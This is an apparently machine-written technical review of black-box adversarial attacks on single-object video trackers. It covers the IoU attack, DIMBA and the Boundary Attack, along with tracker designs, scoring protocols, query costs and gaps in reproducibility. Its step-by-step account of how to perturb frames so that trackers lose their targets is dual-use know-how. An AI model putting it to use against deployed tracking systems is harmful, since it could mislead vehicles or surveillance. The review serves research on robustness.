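# Black-box attacks on visual object trackers: query attacks, transfer between tracker families, and realistic access

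## Single-object trackers and what a black-box attacker can see

Visual object tracking means following one object through a video. A single-object tracker receives the first frame and a box around the object, then reports the object's box in every later frame without further help. Engineers use trackers in autonomous driving, robotics, video surveillance and sports analysis. Trackers can lose an object when it disappears behind something, changes appearance, or passes a similar-looking object, called a distractor.

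In an adversarial attack on a tracker, the attacker changes the video's pixels, usually too little for a viewer to notice, to make the tracker's box leave the object. A white-box attacker has the tracker's weights and can use them to calculate which pixel changes do the most harm. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and has to work from the tracker's outputs or from another tracker that resembles it. How well this works depends on what the tracker keeps from one frame to the next and what it returns to the attacker.

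### One frame through a tracker

Most trackers repeat the same steps for each frame. The tracker crops a search region around the box from the previous frame, on the assumption that the object has not moved far between frames. A neural network turns the crop into features, which are arrays of numbers that describe shapes and textures. The tracker compares these features with a stored description of the object and returns the best match as the new box. Some trackers then update the stored description.

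This loop makes trackers steadier than image classifiers. *IoU Attack* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2021), which presents a black-box attack on trackers, argues that methods built to fool classifiers of still images rarely disturb a tracker's run of coherent boxes. But the tracker also uses each box to place the next crop, so an error in the box moves the crop. If a perturbation pushes the box 30 pixels to the left in frame 51, the crop for frame 52 sits 30 pixels too far left, with the object nearer its edge and more background in the middle. One such push may do no lasting harm, because the object is still inside the crop and a clean frame can bring the box back. Repeated pushes add up, and once the object lies outside the crop, even a clean frame may not help, because the tracker no longer processes the part of the image where the object is. A tracker that revises its stored description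 of the object also learns from the wrong patch.

### The tracker families

*Reproducibility Study on Adversarial Attacks Against Robust Transformer Trackers* (Nourilenjan Nokabadi, Lalonde and Gagné, 2024) describes three tracker families in terms relevant to an attacker.

Siamese trackers pass two images through matching network branches: a stored picture of the object (the template) and the search region. SiamRPN slides the template's features over those of the search region, which is called correlation. This produces candidate boxes, each with a score for object against background and regression values that correct its position and size. The tracker outputs the candidate with the highest score. DaSiamRPN re-ranks the other candidates to weaken distractors, and SiamRPN++ uses a deeper network to extract features. In the basic designs, the network and the first-frame template stay fixed,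 which keeps the tracker fast but also means the attacker faces the same network and template in every frame. Developers still build on correlation where computing power is scarce. *TaCo* (2026) reworks it for small devices, and its lightest version runs at 183.6 frames per second on an embedded neural processor.

DiMP is the standard example of a discriminative tracker. During the video, it fits a small classifier to separate the target from its background, and it updates the classifier as the scene changes. In each new frame, the classifier produces a map of where the target probably is, and a second component turns the map into a box. Its successor, PrDiMP, predicts a full probability density for the box. Neither exposes a list of candidates with class and regression labels. Older correlation-filter trackers also update during the video, so the filter an attacker studies in one frame will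 be different a few seconds later.

Transformer trackers replace the sliding comparison with attention, which represents each image patch as a mixture of other patches weighted by similarity. TransT, the first of them, keeps the Siamese layout, with two convolutional streams, attention layers that fuse them, and separate outputs for classification and regression, so it still produces candidates. MixFormer extracts features and compares them in the same layers. Patches of the search region attend to the template and to each other, while template patches attend only to the template, which saves computation and keeps distractors from affecting the template features. MixFormer also keeps a second template, which it can replace during the video when a scoring module rates a view of the object as reliable enough. It returns one box and one score. ROMTrack carries more information forward by saving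 the template features computed in the previous frame, called variation tokens, and feeding them into the attention layers of the current frame.

Without a candidate list, some white-box attacks cannot run. SPARK and RTAA, both from 2020, work by falsifying the class and regression labels of candidates. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues could run them on SiamRPN, DaSiamRPN and TransT, but not on DiMP, PrDiMP, MixFormer or ROMTrack. The IoU attack ran on all seven, because every tracker returns a box. An attacker with full access to the other four can still use their gradients by writing a new loss for their output.

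The newest family grew out of video segmentation. Segment Anything Model 2 (SAM 2), from Meta, marks the object's exact outline as a mask, and evaluators who need a box draw the tightest one that fits around it. *SAM3RL* (Čížek, Straka and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAM 2 stores past frames in a memory bank of seven slots. One slot permanently holds the first frame, where the user marked the object, and the other six hold the most recent frames. For each new frame, the model uses attention to read from the bank, produces three candidate masks, keeps the one with the highest confidence, and stores the result. SAM 3 inherits this tracker and mostly stores frames in which it detects the object with confidence. Other variants change the storage rule. SAMURAI checks whether the motion is plausible, DAM4SAM reserves part of the bank for frames that help distinguish the object from distractors,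 and SAM2Long keeps several banks in parallel.

In memory-based trackers, errors can carry over from frame to frame through the memory. Čížek and colleagues found a bug in SAM 3's published code that caused this without any attacker. The program sometimes read the first-frame mask before the data had finished copying, so it stored leftovers from the previous video in the permanent memory slot. The tracker then lost the object from the next frame onward. When they fixed the bug, four of the six trackers tested on a long-video benchmark gained between 5.1 and 12.3 points on a 100-point scale. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a related effect by altering only the first frame of a video, which caused lasting damage to SAM 2's tracking.

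### Scoring a tracker

Nearly every measure in the field is based on intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they jointly cover. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so their IoU is 8,000/12,000 = 0.67. An offset of 50 pixels lowers it to 5,000/15,000 = 0.33. IoU depends on size as well as position. A box of 70 by 70 pixels centred inside one of 100 by 100 pixels gives an IoU of 4,900/10,000 = 0.49.

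The simplest protocol, one-pass evaluation, starts the tracker once and lets it run to the end of the video. The success rate is the share of frames in which the IoU between the tracker's box and the human annotation exceeds a threshold; the GOT-10k benchmark uses 0.50 and 0.75. Average overlap (AO) is the mean IoU over the frames. AUC is the area under the curve of success rate against threshold, from 0 to 1. Three frames with IoU 0.9, 0.6 and 0 give a success rate of 2/3 at 0.50 and 1/3 at 0.75, and an AO of 0.5. Their AUC is also 0.5, because AUC equals AO apart from the error from sampling a finite number of thresholds. Many papers also report precision, the share of frames in which the centre of the tracker's box lies within a set distance of the true centre.

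For years, the VOT challenge, a yearly contest between trackers, instead restarted a tracker from the annotation whenever its overlap with the object fell to zero. Jia and colleagues used three editions with this rule (2016, 2018 and 2019). In these editions, accuracy is the mean overlap while tracking succeeds, and robustness counts the losses, so lower is better. From 2020, the organisers started trackers at several preset frames, called anchors, and robustness became the share of the video tracked successfully, so higher is better. Expected average overlap (EAO) combines accuracy and robustness into one number, which is roughly the average overlap to expect on a video of typical length if frames after a loss count as zero.

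The evaluation protocol can change how effective an attack appears. A tracker might hold an overlap of 0.8 for 20 frames of a 100-frame video and then jump to another object for good. In one pass, its AO is 0.16. If it is restarted after the loss, it may hold 0.8 for most of the remaining frames, so its accuracy stays near 0.8 and the damage appears only as one failure. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's effect. Restarts also affect the scores of unattacked trackers. In tests by Jia and colleagues, LTMU, a tracker for long videos that searches for a lost object again, scored almost the same AUC as DiMP on the one-pass benchmark OTB100 (0.672 against 0.671). On VOT2018, its EAO was 0.195 against DiMP's 0.427, which Jia and colleagues attributed to the extra restarts that LTMU's re-detection module causes.

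VOT has since dropped this scheme. *The First Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2023 Challenge Results* (Kristan, 2023) presents new measures, new protocols and annotation by masks alone. *The Third Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2025 Challenge Results* (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2025) adds a real-time contest in which frames arrive at 20 per second, and if the tracker is late, its previous answer is used.

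### Which trackers lead in 2026

Trackers derived from the SAM models made up 92% of the entries to the 2026 VOT challenge, according to Čížek and colleagues. Their own tracker, SAM3RL, trains a small network to choose what SAM 3 keeps in memory, and it has the best scores on 10 of the 12 benchmarks in their main comparison. They compared it only with other SAM-based methods, which they had adapted to SAM 3 themselves. The table lists their measurements alongside the self-reported scores of two other recent trackers, TaCo-B and TLCTrack (*Continuous Token-Level Spatio-Temporal Context Modeling for Visual Object Tracking*, 2026). All scores are out of 100.

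| Tracker | VOTS2026 (quality) | LaSOT (AUC) | GOT-10k (AO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM3RL | 70.0 | 78.4 | 84.8 |
| SAM 3 | 66.4 | 75.9 | 84.7 |
| SAM 2.1, large | 57.9 | 69.9 | 80.6 |
| TLCTrack | – | – | 77.5 |
| TaCo-B | – | 65.6 | 69.5 |

GOT-10k's rules forbid any overlap between the kinds of object used in training and in testing. *Models as Tools* (2026) warns that trackers built on large pre-trained models may no longer meet this condition, since nobody has kept the test kinds out of the pre-training data. TLCTrack's claimed best result on GOT-10k and SAM 3's higher score may therefore not be comparable. The videos are also short, averaging 127 frames against 2,448 for LaSOT, so losing the target early affects fewer frames. Small differences in AUC can come from the scoring software alone. On an extension of LaSOT, Čížek and colleagues found that some common toolkits inflate scores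 by up to 1.7 points.

SAM-based trackers still appear to outperform the older transformer trackers. On VOT2020, *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) reports an EAO 25% higher for DAM4SAM than for MixViT, a later relative of MixFormer. Robustness results for SiamRPN++, DiMP and MixFormer therefore concern trackers that no longer lead, and we can't assume those results hold for SAM-based trackers without testing them.

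### What the attacker reads

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 59 black-box attacks on image classifiers, sorts attacks by the information available to the attacker. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters. A score-based attacker queries the model and reads the confidence it assigns to each possible answer, which shows whether a change to the image has brought the model closer to an error. A decision-based attacker reads only the final answer. A transfer attacker computes the perturbation from the gradients of a surrogate model and applies it to the victim model in the hope that both make the same mistake, so this attacker need not query the victim.

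Trackers do not fit this scheme exactly, because they output a box. When a decision-based attacker alters a classifier's input without flipping the label, the attacker learns nothing about how close the change came. A tracker's box can shift by a few pixels, so the attacker can compute the IoU between the boxes from the altered and clean frames. This gives a graded signal between 0 and 1 without any confidence score. Jia and colleagues class their attack as decision-based because it uses only boxes, but it gets richer feedback than decision-based attacks on classifiers. Unlike those attacks, it also requires the attacker to restore the tracker's state between queries, because that state changes with every frame.

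Whether a score-based attack is possible depends more on the tracker's interface than on its architecture. SiamRPN computes a score for every candidate and SAM 2 estimates the quality of each of its three masks, but a product built on either may return only the bounding box. Benchmarks for long videos, however, require the tracker to report its confidence that the object is present.

The white-box and black-box labels also depend on the experiment, so readers have to check which tracker supplied the gradients. Jia and colleagues list the cooling-shrinking attack (CSA) as white-box and SPARK as black-box, while Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues list them the other way round. Both are right about their own experiments. CSA trains its noise generators on SiamRPN++, which was the victim in the first study, whereas the second study applied the trained generators to other trackers. SPARK computes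 its noise from gradients, which the first study took from a surrogate and the second took from the victim.

The access an attacker needs also depends on where the noise enters. CSA, SPARK and RTAA alter the template or the search region, which are crops that exist inside the tracker's software. The IoU attack can alter the whole frame. Someone who controls only the video feed can alter the frame directly, but can alter the crops only by working out which part of the frame the tracker will crop and how it will resize it.

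### Losing the object or steering the box

An untargeted attack succeeds when the tracker loses the object, so almost any wrong box will do. A targeted attack has a far stricter aim, because the box must follow a position, path or size that the attacker chose beforehand. Some attacks count as untargeted even though they aim for a particular kind of error. CSA, for example, tries to shrink the box. The attack by Gebremedhin and colleagues draws the tracker towards distractors in the scene, but they call it primarily untargeted because the attacker doesn't choose the distractor in advance.

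### How large a change

Fooling a tracker proves little if the attack can change the frame without limit, so researchers limit the perturbation or at least measure it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it gives large individual changes more weight.

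These measures can give very different results for the same pair of images. In a grey image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, changing every pixel by 2 gives an L-infinity norm of 2, an L1 norm of 2,000,000 and an L2 norm of 2,000. Changing a patch of 100 by 100 pixels by 200 gives the same L1 norm, but an L2 norm of 20,000 and an L-infinity norm of 200. A viewer would probably miss the first change but easily see the second. Structural similarity (SSIM) is closer to what people notice. It compares brightness, contrast and structure in small neighbourhoods and equals 1 for identical images. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues use SSIM to judge how visible a perturbation is and the L1 norm to measure its sparsity. They describe the IoU attack's noise as bounded in L1, while Jia and colleagues report its size in L2, so noise limits from the two papers cannot be compared without conversion.

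These numbers describe a single frame, so they don't measure how many frames the attacker altered. An attacker can stay within a limit of 8 on every pixel while adding noise to one frame or to 2,000. Trackers also lose some accuracy under random noise, so even when the norm is small, the damage may not all come from the attacker's choice of noise. Jia and colleagues therefore ran each tracker a third time, with random noise of the same size as the attack's. The difference in accuracy between that run and the attacked run is the damage due to the search for harmful noise.

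## The IoU attack: searching for noise with only the predicted box

Jia and colleagues presented the IoU attack at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. The attacker can run the tracker on any altered frame but sees only the box it returns. The attacker uses these boxes to find a separate noise pattern for each frame from the second onward, working in order without needing later frames. The search closely resembles an earlier attack on image classifiers, which is easier to follow.

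### The Boundary Attack on classifiers

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which fools a classifier using only the label it returns. Almost every small change to a photograph of a cat still gives the label "cat", so the attack starts from an image of random noise, which the classifier already labels as something else. It then moves this image gradually toward the photograph while keeping the label wrong.

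In each round, the attacker first makes a random sideways change, which leaves the image at the same distance from the photograph, and queries the classifier. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step straight toward the photograph and queries again. The attacker undoes any change that brings back the label "cat", so the image moves along the boundary between the images that the classifier labels "cat" and those it doesn't. The attack also adjusts its step lengths. About half of the sideways changes should keep the wrong label, and if far fewer do, the attack shortens them. The attack ends when the steps toward the photograph have shrunk to almost nothing.

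The resulting noise was about as faint as that of attacks with full access to the gradients, but the search took far more runs of the model. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million runs per image. Of the gradient-based attacks, Carlini & Wagner needed 16,000 runs and as many gradients, and DeepFool needed 7 runs and 37 gradients. Brendel and colleagues point out that their attack needs far fewer runs if the noise only has to be hard to see, rather than as small as possible. Later attacks on classifiers needed fewer queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) puts a successful query attack at hundreds to thousands of queries, and *ADBA* (2024) reports high success with few queries by comparing candidate directions at an approximate boundary.

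The IoU attack keeps the two-part step but moves in the opposite direction, from the clean frame toward heavy noise. This works because the box gives graded feedback from the start. If a change to the frame lowers the overlap with the clean box from 0.95 to 0.90, the attacker knows that the change helped.

### The score that guides the search

For each altered frame, the attacker computes a score from three boxes and tries to make it as low as possible:

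S = λ·S_spatial + (1 − λ)·S_temporal

S_spatial is the IoU between the tracker's box on the altered frame and its box on the clean version of the same frame. S_temporal is the IoU between the box on the altered frame and the clean box from the previous frame. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, balances the two scores.

Suppose all boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and the object moves 10 pixels to the right between two frames. One noise pattern pushes the new box 20 pixels too far to the right. Its overlap with the clean box is 8,000/12,000 = 0.67. Its overlap with the previous box, which is 30 pixels away, is 7,000/13,000 = 0.54. With λ = 0.5, the score is 0.60.

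A second noise pattern pushes the box 20 pixels too far to the left. S_spatial is again 0.67, but the box is only 10 pixels from the previous one, so S_temporal is 9,000/11,000 = 0.82 and the score is 0.74. Both boxes are equally wrong in the current frame, but the attack selects the one on the right because the temporal term rewards noise that makes the box overshoot in the direction of motion. If the object stands still, the two clean boxes coincide and the temporal term adds no information.

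The attack pushes the box away from where the tracker would otherwise have put it. The score doesn't use human annotations, because the attacker has one only for the first frame. If the tracker was already following the wrong thing, the attack could therefore push the box back toward the right object.

### One frame under attack

The attack treats a frame as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value and measures noise as the distance from the clean frame. For example, if a clean two-pixel image has values (100, 100), an altered image with values (103, 104) lies at a distance of √(9 + 16) = 5. So do (105, 100), (96, 103) and many others, all on a circle around the clean image. They contain equal amounts of noise, but the tracker may respond to each differently.

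The attacker also needs a heavy-noise image, which Jia and colleagues make by adding uniform noise strong enough to make the overlap low. Moving straight from the clean frame toward this image would tend to lower the score as the noise grew. But the directions of increasing noise and falling score only roughly match, and the search uses this difference.

In each round, the attacker generates several random candidates at the same distance from the clean frame as the current image, runs the tracker on each, and keeps the one with the lowest score. This sideways move lowers the score without adding noise. The attacker then takes a small step toward the heavy-noise image, which adds noise. For example, if the chosen candidate is (96, 103) and the heavy-noise image is (40, 150), moving 5% of the way gives (93.2, 105.35), and the distance from the clean image grows from 5 to about 8.7. The attacker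 tries different step sizes until one lowers the score, then starts the next round from the new image.

The search on each frame ends when the score falls below a preset threshold or the noise reaches its maximum. The attacker then saves the noise and adds a fraction α of it to the next frame before searching again. This helps the next search because neighbouring frames look much alike, so noise that worked on one may still have some effect on the other.

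The published description isn't enough to rebuild the attack. Jia and colleagues give no values for λ, α, the number of candidates, the number of rounds or the two stopping limits. The pseudocode also leaves the first round unclear, because the current image is then the starting frame itself, at distance zero, and any added noise would change that distance. A working program must therefore start a small distance from that frame. It must also adjust the random candidates to the right distance, because they would almost never land there by chance. The Boundary Attack does this by projecting them onto a sphere around the original image, and the IoU attack presumably does the same.

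Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran the published code for their reproducibility study and report some of the missing details. The original noise limit was 10,000, and the number of steps toward the heavy-noise image had no limit. They describe 10,000 as a bound on the L1 norm, but an L2 norm is more plausible if pixel values run from 0 to 255. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values, so an L1 norm of 10,000 would allow an average change of about 0.01 per value, which is too small to see. An L2 norm of 10,000 corresponds to a typical change of about 10.

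How long the attack takes depends heavily on the random noise it starts from. In tests against ROMTrack, Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues capped the loop at 10 steps to save time, but some videos were still unfinished after 48 hours. They attributed this to a poor starting point. When they restarted the program from different random noise, it reached the next video in less than two hours. This need not contradict Jia and colleagues' earlier finding that the type of starting noise makes little difference to the damage, because that finding concerns how far the tracker drifts, not how long the search takes. But since an unlucky start can make the search many times longer, the average number of queries is a poor guide to the worst case.

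### Queries per frame

On average, the attack used 21.2 queries per frame against SiamRPN++, 31.4 against DiMP and 54.2 against LTMU. These counts include both the candidates and the trial steps toward heavy noise. If a round used five candidates and two trial steps, for example, the SiamRPN++ average would allow about three rounds per frame. Jia and colleagues also compared the noise from successive rounds and found that it grew steadily in a consistent direction, which they say helped keep the number of queries down.

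Twenty queries per frame is far fewer than the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million, but the two attacks have different goals. The Boundary Attack looks for the smallest possible noise on one image, while the IoU attack stops as soon as the box has moved far enough, then repeats the process on the next frame. The queries add up over a video. Videos in NFS30, one of the benchmarks that Jia and colleagues used, average 479 frames, so the attack needs about 10,000 queries per video for SiamRPN++ and 26,000 for LTMU. At the same rates, videos in VOT2018-LT, which average 4,200 frames, would need about 89,000 and 228,000. *DIMBA* (Yin, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022), a later paper on a rival attack, gives much larger counts for the IoU attack.

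SiamRPN++, the only one of the three trackers that doesn't update itself during the video, took the fewest queries to attack. Updating may make the search harder, but the experiment can't show this because the three trackers differ in many other ways.

### How much of the damage plain noise explains

Jia and colleagues ran their control with random noise of the same size on every benchmark. The table shows their scores for three VOT editions and OTB100, and the share of the total drop that random noise alone causes.

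| Benchmark | Tracker | Clean | Random noise | IoU attack | Share of drop from random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT2018 (EAO) | SiamRPN++ | 0.413 | 0.301 | 0.129 | 39% |
| | DiMP | 0.427 | 0.363 | 0.248 | 36% |
| | LTMU | 0.195 | 0.178 | 0.120 | 23% |
| VOT2019 (EAO) | SiamRPN++ | 0.287 | 0.220 | 0.124 | 41% |
| | DiMP | 0.332 | 0.284 | 0.195 | 35% |
| | LTMU | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.150 | 51% |
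| VOT2016 (EAO) | SiamRPN++ | 0.461 | 0.331 | 0.183 | 47% |
| | DiMP | 0.449 | 0.404 | 0.256 | 23% |
| | LTMU | 0.236 | 0.233 | 0.170 | 5% |
| OTB100 (AUC) | SiamRPN++ | 0.695 | 0.631 | 0.499 | 33% |
| | DiMP | 0.671 | 0.659 | 0.592 | 15% |
| | LTMU | 0.672 | 0.622 | 0.517 | 32% |

On VOT2018, the IoU attack lowers the EAO of SiamRPN++ by 0.284, which is 69% of the clean score. Random noise lowers it by 0.112, or 39% of that drop, and the choice of noise accounts for the remaining 0.172. For DiMP, the choice of noise accounts for 0.115 of a total drop of 0.179, and for LTMU, 0.058 of 0.075. The search therefore adds to the damage against all three trackers, but attributing the full 69% drop for SiamRPN++ to it considerably overstates its effect.

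Most of this damage comes from the tracker losing the object. Over the 60 videos of VOT2018, SiamRPN++ lost the object 51 times on clean frames, 78 times under random noise and 250 times under attack. Its accuracy, which covers only the frames before a loss, fell only slightly, from 0.602 to 0.568.

The share of EAO that LTMU loses varies from 5% to 51% between VOT editions, so we can learn little about that tracker from it. LTMU's search for lost objects triggers restarts, which lower its clean EAO so much that a difference of 0.02 changes the percentage a great deal. Results are steadier on OTB100, where trackers are not restarted. Under attack there, SiamRPN++ loses 28% of its AUC, LTMU 23% and DiMP 12%.

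Which tracker loses most depends on the benchmark, so these results don't support a general ranking of the three. On NFS30, LTMU loses most (26.8%), ahead of SiamRPN++ (22.6%) and DiMP (11.2%), while random noise causes losses of 8.2%, 8.4% and 3.7% respectively. On the long videos of VOT2018-LT, LTMU loses least. Its F-score, which combines how accurate the reported boxes are with how often the tracker finds the object, falls by 14.8%, compared with about 27% for the other two. This may be because LTMU can search for an object it has lost, and long videos give it more time to do so. DiMP does well in the two one-pass tests on shorter videos but has no advantage over SiamRPN++ on the long ones.

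The comparison between trackers has another weakness. The search stops early if the score falls quickly and otherwise continues up to the noise limit, so different trackers receive different numbers of queries and may receive different amounts of noise. The random-noise control corrects for noise size within each tracker, but comparing two trackers' performance losses still doesn't show how each would perform under the same number of queries and amount of noise.

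An independent run supports the main result. Yin and colleagues applied the IoU attack to SiamRPN++ on VOT2018 and measured an EAO of 0.129, the same as in the original paper. On OTB100 they measured 0.496, compared with 0.499 originally. Their random noise did less harm than the original paper's. It lowered the EAO from 0.415 to 0.351, which is 22% of the drop caused by the attack, compared with 39% in the original paper. They may have matched the noise to their own attack, which alters only the frames on which a tracker starts, so the two papers' noise controls may not be equally strong.

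Their results also make DiMP's robustness on OTB100 less certain. When they attacked its successor, PrDiMP, on that benchmark, its AUC fell from 0.695 to 0.465, a loss of 33%, compared with the 12% that Jia and colleagues found for DiMP. On VOT2018, the two trackers' losses were close, at 38% and 42%. The OTB100 results don't contradict each other, since the trackers differ, but such a large gap on only one benchmark is a reason not to treat discriminative trackers as resistant to this attack.

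On OTB100, the IoU attack lowers SiamRPN++'s AUC by 19.6 points on a 100-point scale and its precision by 26.1. These drops are a little over half as large as those from the cooling-shrinking attack, a white-box attack in this test, which lowers AUC by 37.2 and precision by 44.3. Jia and colleagues describe their own result as "slightly worse". They also tried a fixed noise pattern designed to fool image classifiers on any picture, which lowered AUC by 2.7 points. Random noise in the control lowered it by 6.4, so the fixed pattern was probably fainter. An attack's lead in this comparison may therefore come partly from using more noise. In Jia and colleagues' measurements on VOT2018, EAO fell as the L2 norm of the noise increased.

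### What the temporal parts contribute

Jia and colleagues present the use of motion between frames as the main advance over attacks on still images. They tested its two parts by removing them one at a time. The table shows the tracker's EAO under each version of the attack, where a lower value means a stronger attack.

| Tracker | Benchmark | Full attack | Without temporal term | Without carry-over |
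|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | VOT2018 | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| | VOT2016 | 0.183 | 0.189 | 0.190 |
| DiMP | VOT2018 | 0.248 | 0.257 | 0.261 |
| | VOT2016 | 0.256 | 0.275 | 0.295 |
| LTMU | VOT2018 | 0.120 | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| | VOT2016 | 0.170 | 0.184 | 0.189 |

The full attack is strongest in every row, but for SiamRPN++ the margins are small. On VOT2018, the attack keeps 93% of its damage without the temporal term and 98% without the carry-over, so the frame-by-frame search for noise that moves the box causes nearly all the damage. The results for DiMP are similar on VOT2018, at 95% and 93%, but on VOT2016 removing the carry-over reduces the damage by a fifth.

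LTMU is the exception. On VOT2018, the attack keeps only 64% of its damage without the temporal term and 60% without the carry-over, compared with 79% and 71% on VOT2016. The absolute changes are no more than 0.030 in EAO, and they look large as percentages partly because LTMU's EAO was already low before the attack.

The temporal term probably has little effect because most objects move only a short distance between two frames. The previous clean box and the current one nearly coincide, so the two overlaps carry almost the same information. The term should matter more for fast objects, but Jia and colleagues didn't break the results down by speed. They also didn't test a version with both ingredients removed. Either one might make up for the loss of the other, so the experiment doesn't show how well a purely frame-by-frame attack would do. They report no repeated runs, and because the search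 is random, a difference of 0.005 could easily be due to chance.

The carry-over might also be worth keeping to save queries, even if it doesn't make the attack stronger, because a search that starts from useful noise should finish sooner. The ablation can't show whether it does, because it reports only EAO and not query counts.

### Restoring the tracker between queries

The attack compares the boxes that a tracker returns for many versions of the same frame, which makes sense only if the tracker starts each run from the same state. Jia and colleagues don't mention restoring the state, but their pseudocode depends on it. The pseudocode runs the tracker on the clean frame, then on each candidate in turn, and picks the candidate with the lowest score as if nothing else had changed between runs.

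SiamRPN++ has little state to restore. Its template stays fixed, so the program mainly has to reset the position and size of the last box. Without this reset, the first candidate's box would shift the search region for the second, whose score would then depend partly on the first. The attack could then select noise that had no useful effect.

The program has more to restore after each query when the tracker updates itself. DiMP revises its object-versus-background classifier as the video goes on. If every query counted as a new frame, DiMP could learn from about 31 noisy versions of each frame, although the finished video contains only one. Damage from the extra training images would then be mistaken for damage from the one perturbed frame. To avoid this, the program has to restore the classifier and the stored images used to train it. For LTMU, it also has to restore the module that decides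 when to update and the search for lost objects. In newer designs, each query would overwrite other memory that the next query needs, such as ROMTrack's variation tokens or SAM 2's memory bank.

A researcher can test whether an experiment reset the tracker correctly by saving the finished video, with one perturbed version of each frame, and running a fresh copy of the tracker on it once. If the tracker contains no randomness and the resets were complete, it should return the same boxes as during the attack.

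The reset also limits who could carry out the attack. On a researcher's own computer, saving and restoring the tracker's variables takes a few lines of code. But someone who can do that usually has the tracker's software, including its weights, and could compute gradients instead. An outsider would need an interface that offers a reset, or would have to start a new session for each query and replay the video up to the current frame. For a video of 479 frames at 21.2 queries per frame, replaying raises the total from about 10,000 processed frames to about 2.4 million. Neither option works on a live camera feed, because each frame arrives only once and the tracker then processes the next one.

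Once the tracker has drifted, the "clean" reference box for the next frame could come from two sources. One is a second copy of the tracker that follows the untouched video, in which case the attack always pushes away from the original track. The other is the attacked tracker itself, run on the clean version of that frame. Its box would already be in the wrong place, and further noise would push the tracker away from there, perhaps back toward the object.

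The pseudocode includes only one tracker, which suggests the second reading. But the text defines the reference as the tracker's performance without any noise, which fits the first. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues describe a third variant in their own runs. They compare the candidate's box with the box from the first noisy image the attack creates for the frame, and with the last box in the tracking loop. For a small perturbation in an early frame, these versions give nearly the same score. The scores diverge once the tracker has lost the object, so two implementations of the IoU attack could behave quite differently for the rest of a long video.

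## DIMBA: perturbing only the first frame, and how queries are counted

DIMBA, short for "discretely masked black-box attack", adds noise only to the frame on which the tracker starts. The IoU attack searches for new noise on every frame. Yin and colleagues present DIMBA as a way to save queries because it avoids repeating that search.

Perturbing only the first frame can degrade tracking for the rest of the video because the tracker builds its model of the target from that frame. The user still draws the box in the right place, but the attack has changed the pixels inside it. SiamRPN++ takes its template from these pixels, and PrDiMP trains its first classifier on them.

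### From heavy noise to fainter noise

DIMBA works in the same direction as the Boundary Attack on classifiers. The attacker starts with noise heavy enough to make the tracker fail, then shrinks it. To judge an altered first frame, the attacker puts it in front of the clean remainder of the video, runs the tracker to the end and computes a score:

score = 0.4 · A′/A + 0.6 · (R + 1)/(R′ + 1)

A is the tracker's average overlap with the object on the clean video, and R is the number of frames in which it has lost the object. A′ and R′ are the same measures with the altered first frame. The clean video scores 1, and a lower score means more damage. If the noise lowers the overlap from 0.60 to 0.45 and raises the number of lost frames from 4 to 20, the score is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 5/21 = 0.44. Both measures reduce a frame's weight by 10% for each interval of video before it. If an interval lasts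 one second, a frame ten seconds in counts about a third as much as one at the start.

The printed formula for R appears to be wrong. It counts the frames in which the box still touches the object, but the score makes sense only if R counts failures, as Yin and colleagues' text suggests.

The attacker builds the heavy noise in two ways, one of which is a random search with momentum. In each round, the attacker tries 15 random changes to the first frame and runs the tracker on each. The attacker combines the change that gives the lowest score with half of the previous round's direction to get a new direction, then moves every pixel value half a unit up or down in that direction. After 128 rounds, a pixel value can have changed by up to 64 on the scale from 0 to 255.

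The other method takes noise from real pictures. The attacker picks other videos at random, cuts out the parts of their first frames that stand out most, and adds them to the frame under attack. Each method supplies 15 candidates. The attacker ranks all 30 by damage and amount of noise and keeps the best 20.

Much of this noise lies in places that hardly affect the tracker, such as the corners of the frame, so a small neural network learns which noise to remove. It divides the frame into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and, at each step, picks the patch whose noise seems least important. The attacker deletes that noise and runs the tracker again. The network receives a reward while the attack still degrades tracking and a penalty when too much of that effect is lost.

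The attack can weaken considerably before the network stops removing noise. Removal stops when the overlap rises above 1.5 times its value under the full noise, or when the failure measure drops below 40% of its own full-noise value. If the full noise had pushed the overlap down to 0.30, the network could keep removing noise until the overlap passed 0.45. Yin and colleagues train the network in advance, then fine-tune it on the candidates for the video under attack.

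The last step shrinks the remaining noise with Sign-OPT, an existing method for attacking classifiers. Sign-OPT treats the noise as a direction in the space of possible images. For a given direction, the attacker uses binary search to find the shortest distance at which the tracker still fails badly enough. The attacker then tilts the direction slightly in 100 random ways, records only whether each tilt makes that distance shorter or longer, and averages the results to choose which way to turn. With the published settings, the attacker does this 60 times for each candidate.

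### Damage compared with the IoU attack

Yin and colleagues tested both attacks on VOT2018. Two of the trackers they attacked, ADNet and TrTr, have not come up before. ADNet moves its box through a series of small actions learned by reinforcement learning, and TrTr is a transformer tracker. The table gives EAO, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Tracker | Clean | DIMBA | IoU attack | Random noise |
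|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 0.415 | 0.121 | 0.129 | 0.351 |
| ADNet | 0.329 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.317 |
| TrTr | 0.493 | 0.343 | 0.336 | 0.488 |
| DaSiamRPN | 0.382 | 0.159 | 0.124 | 0.347 |
| PrDiMP | 0.442 | 0.311 | 0.275 | 0.425 |

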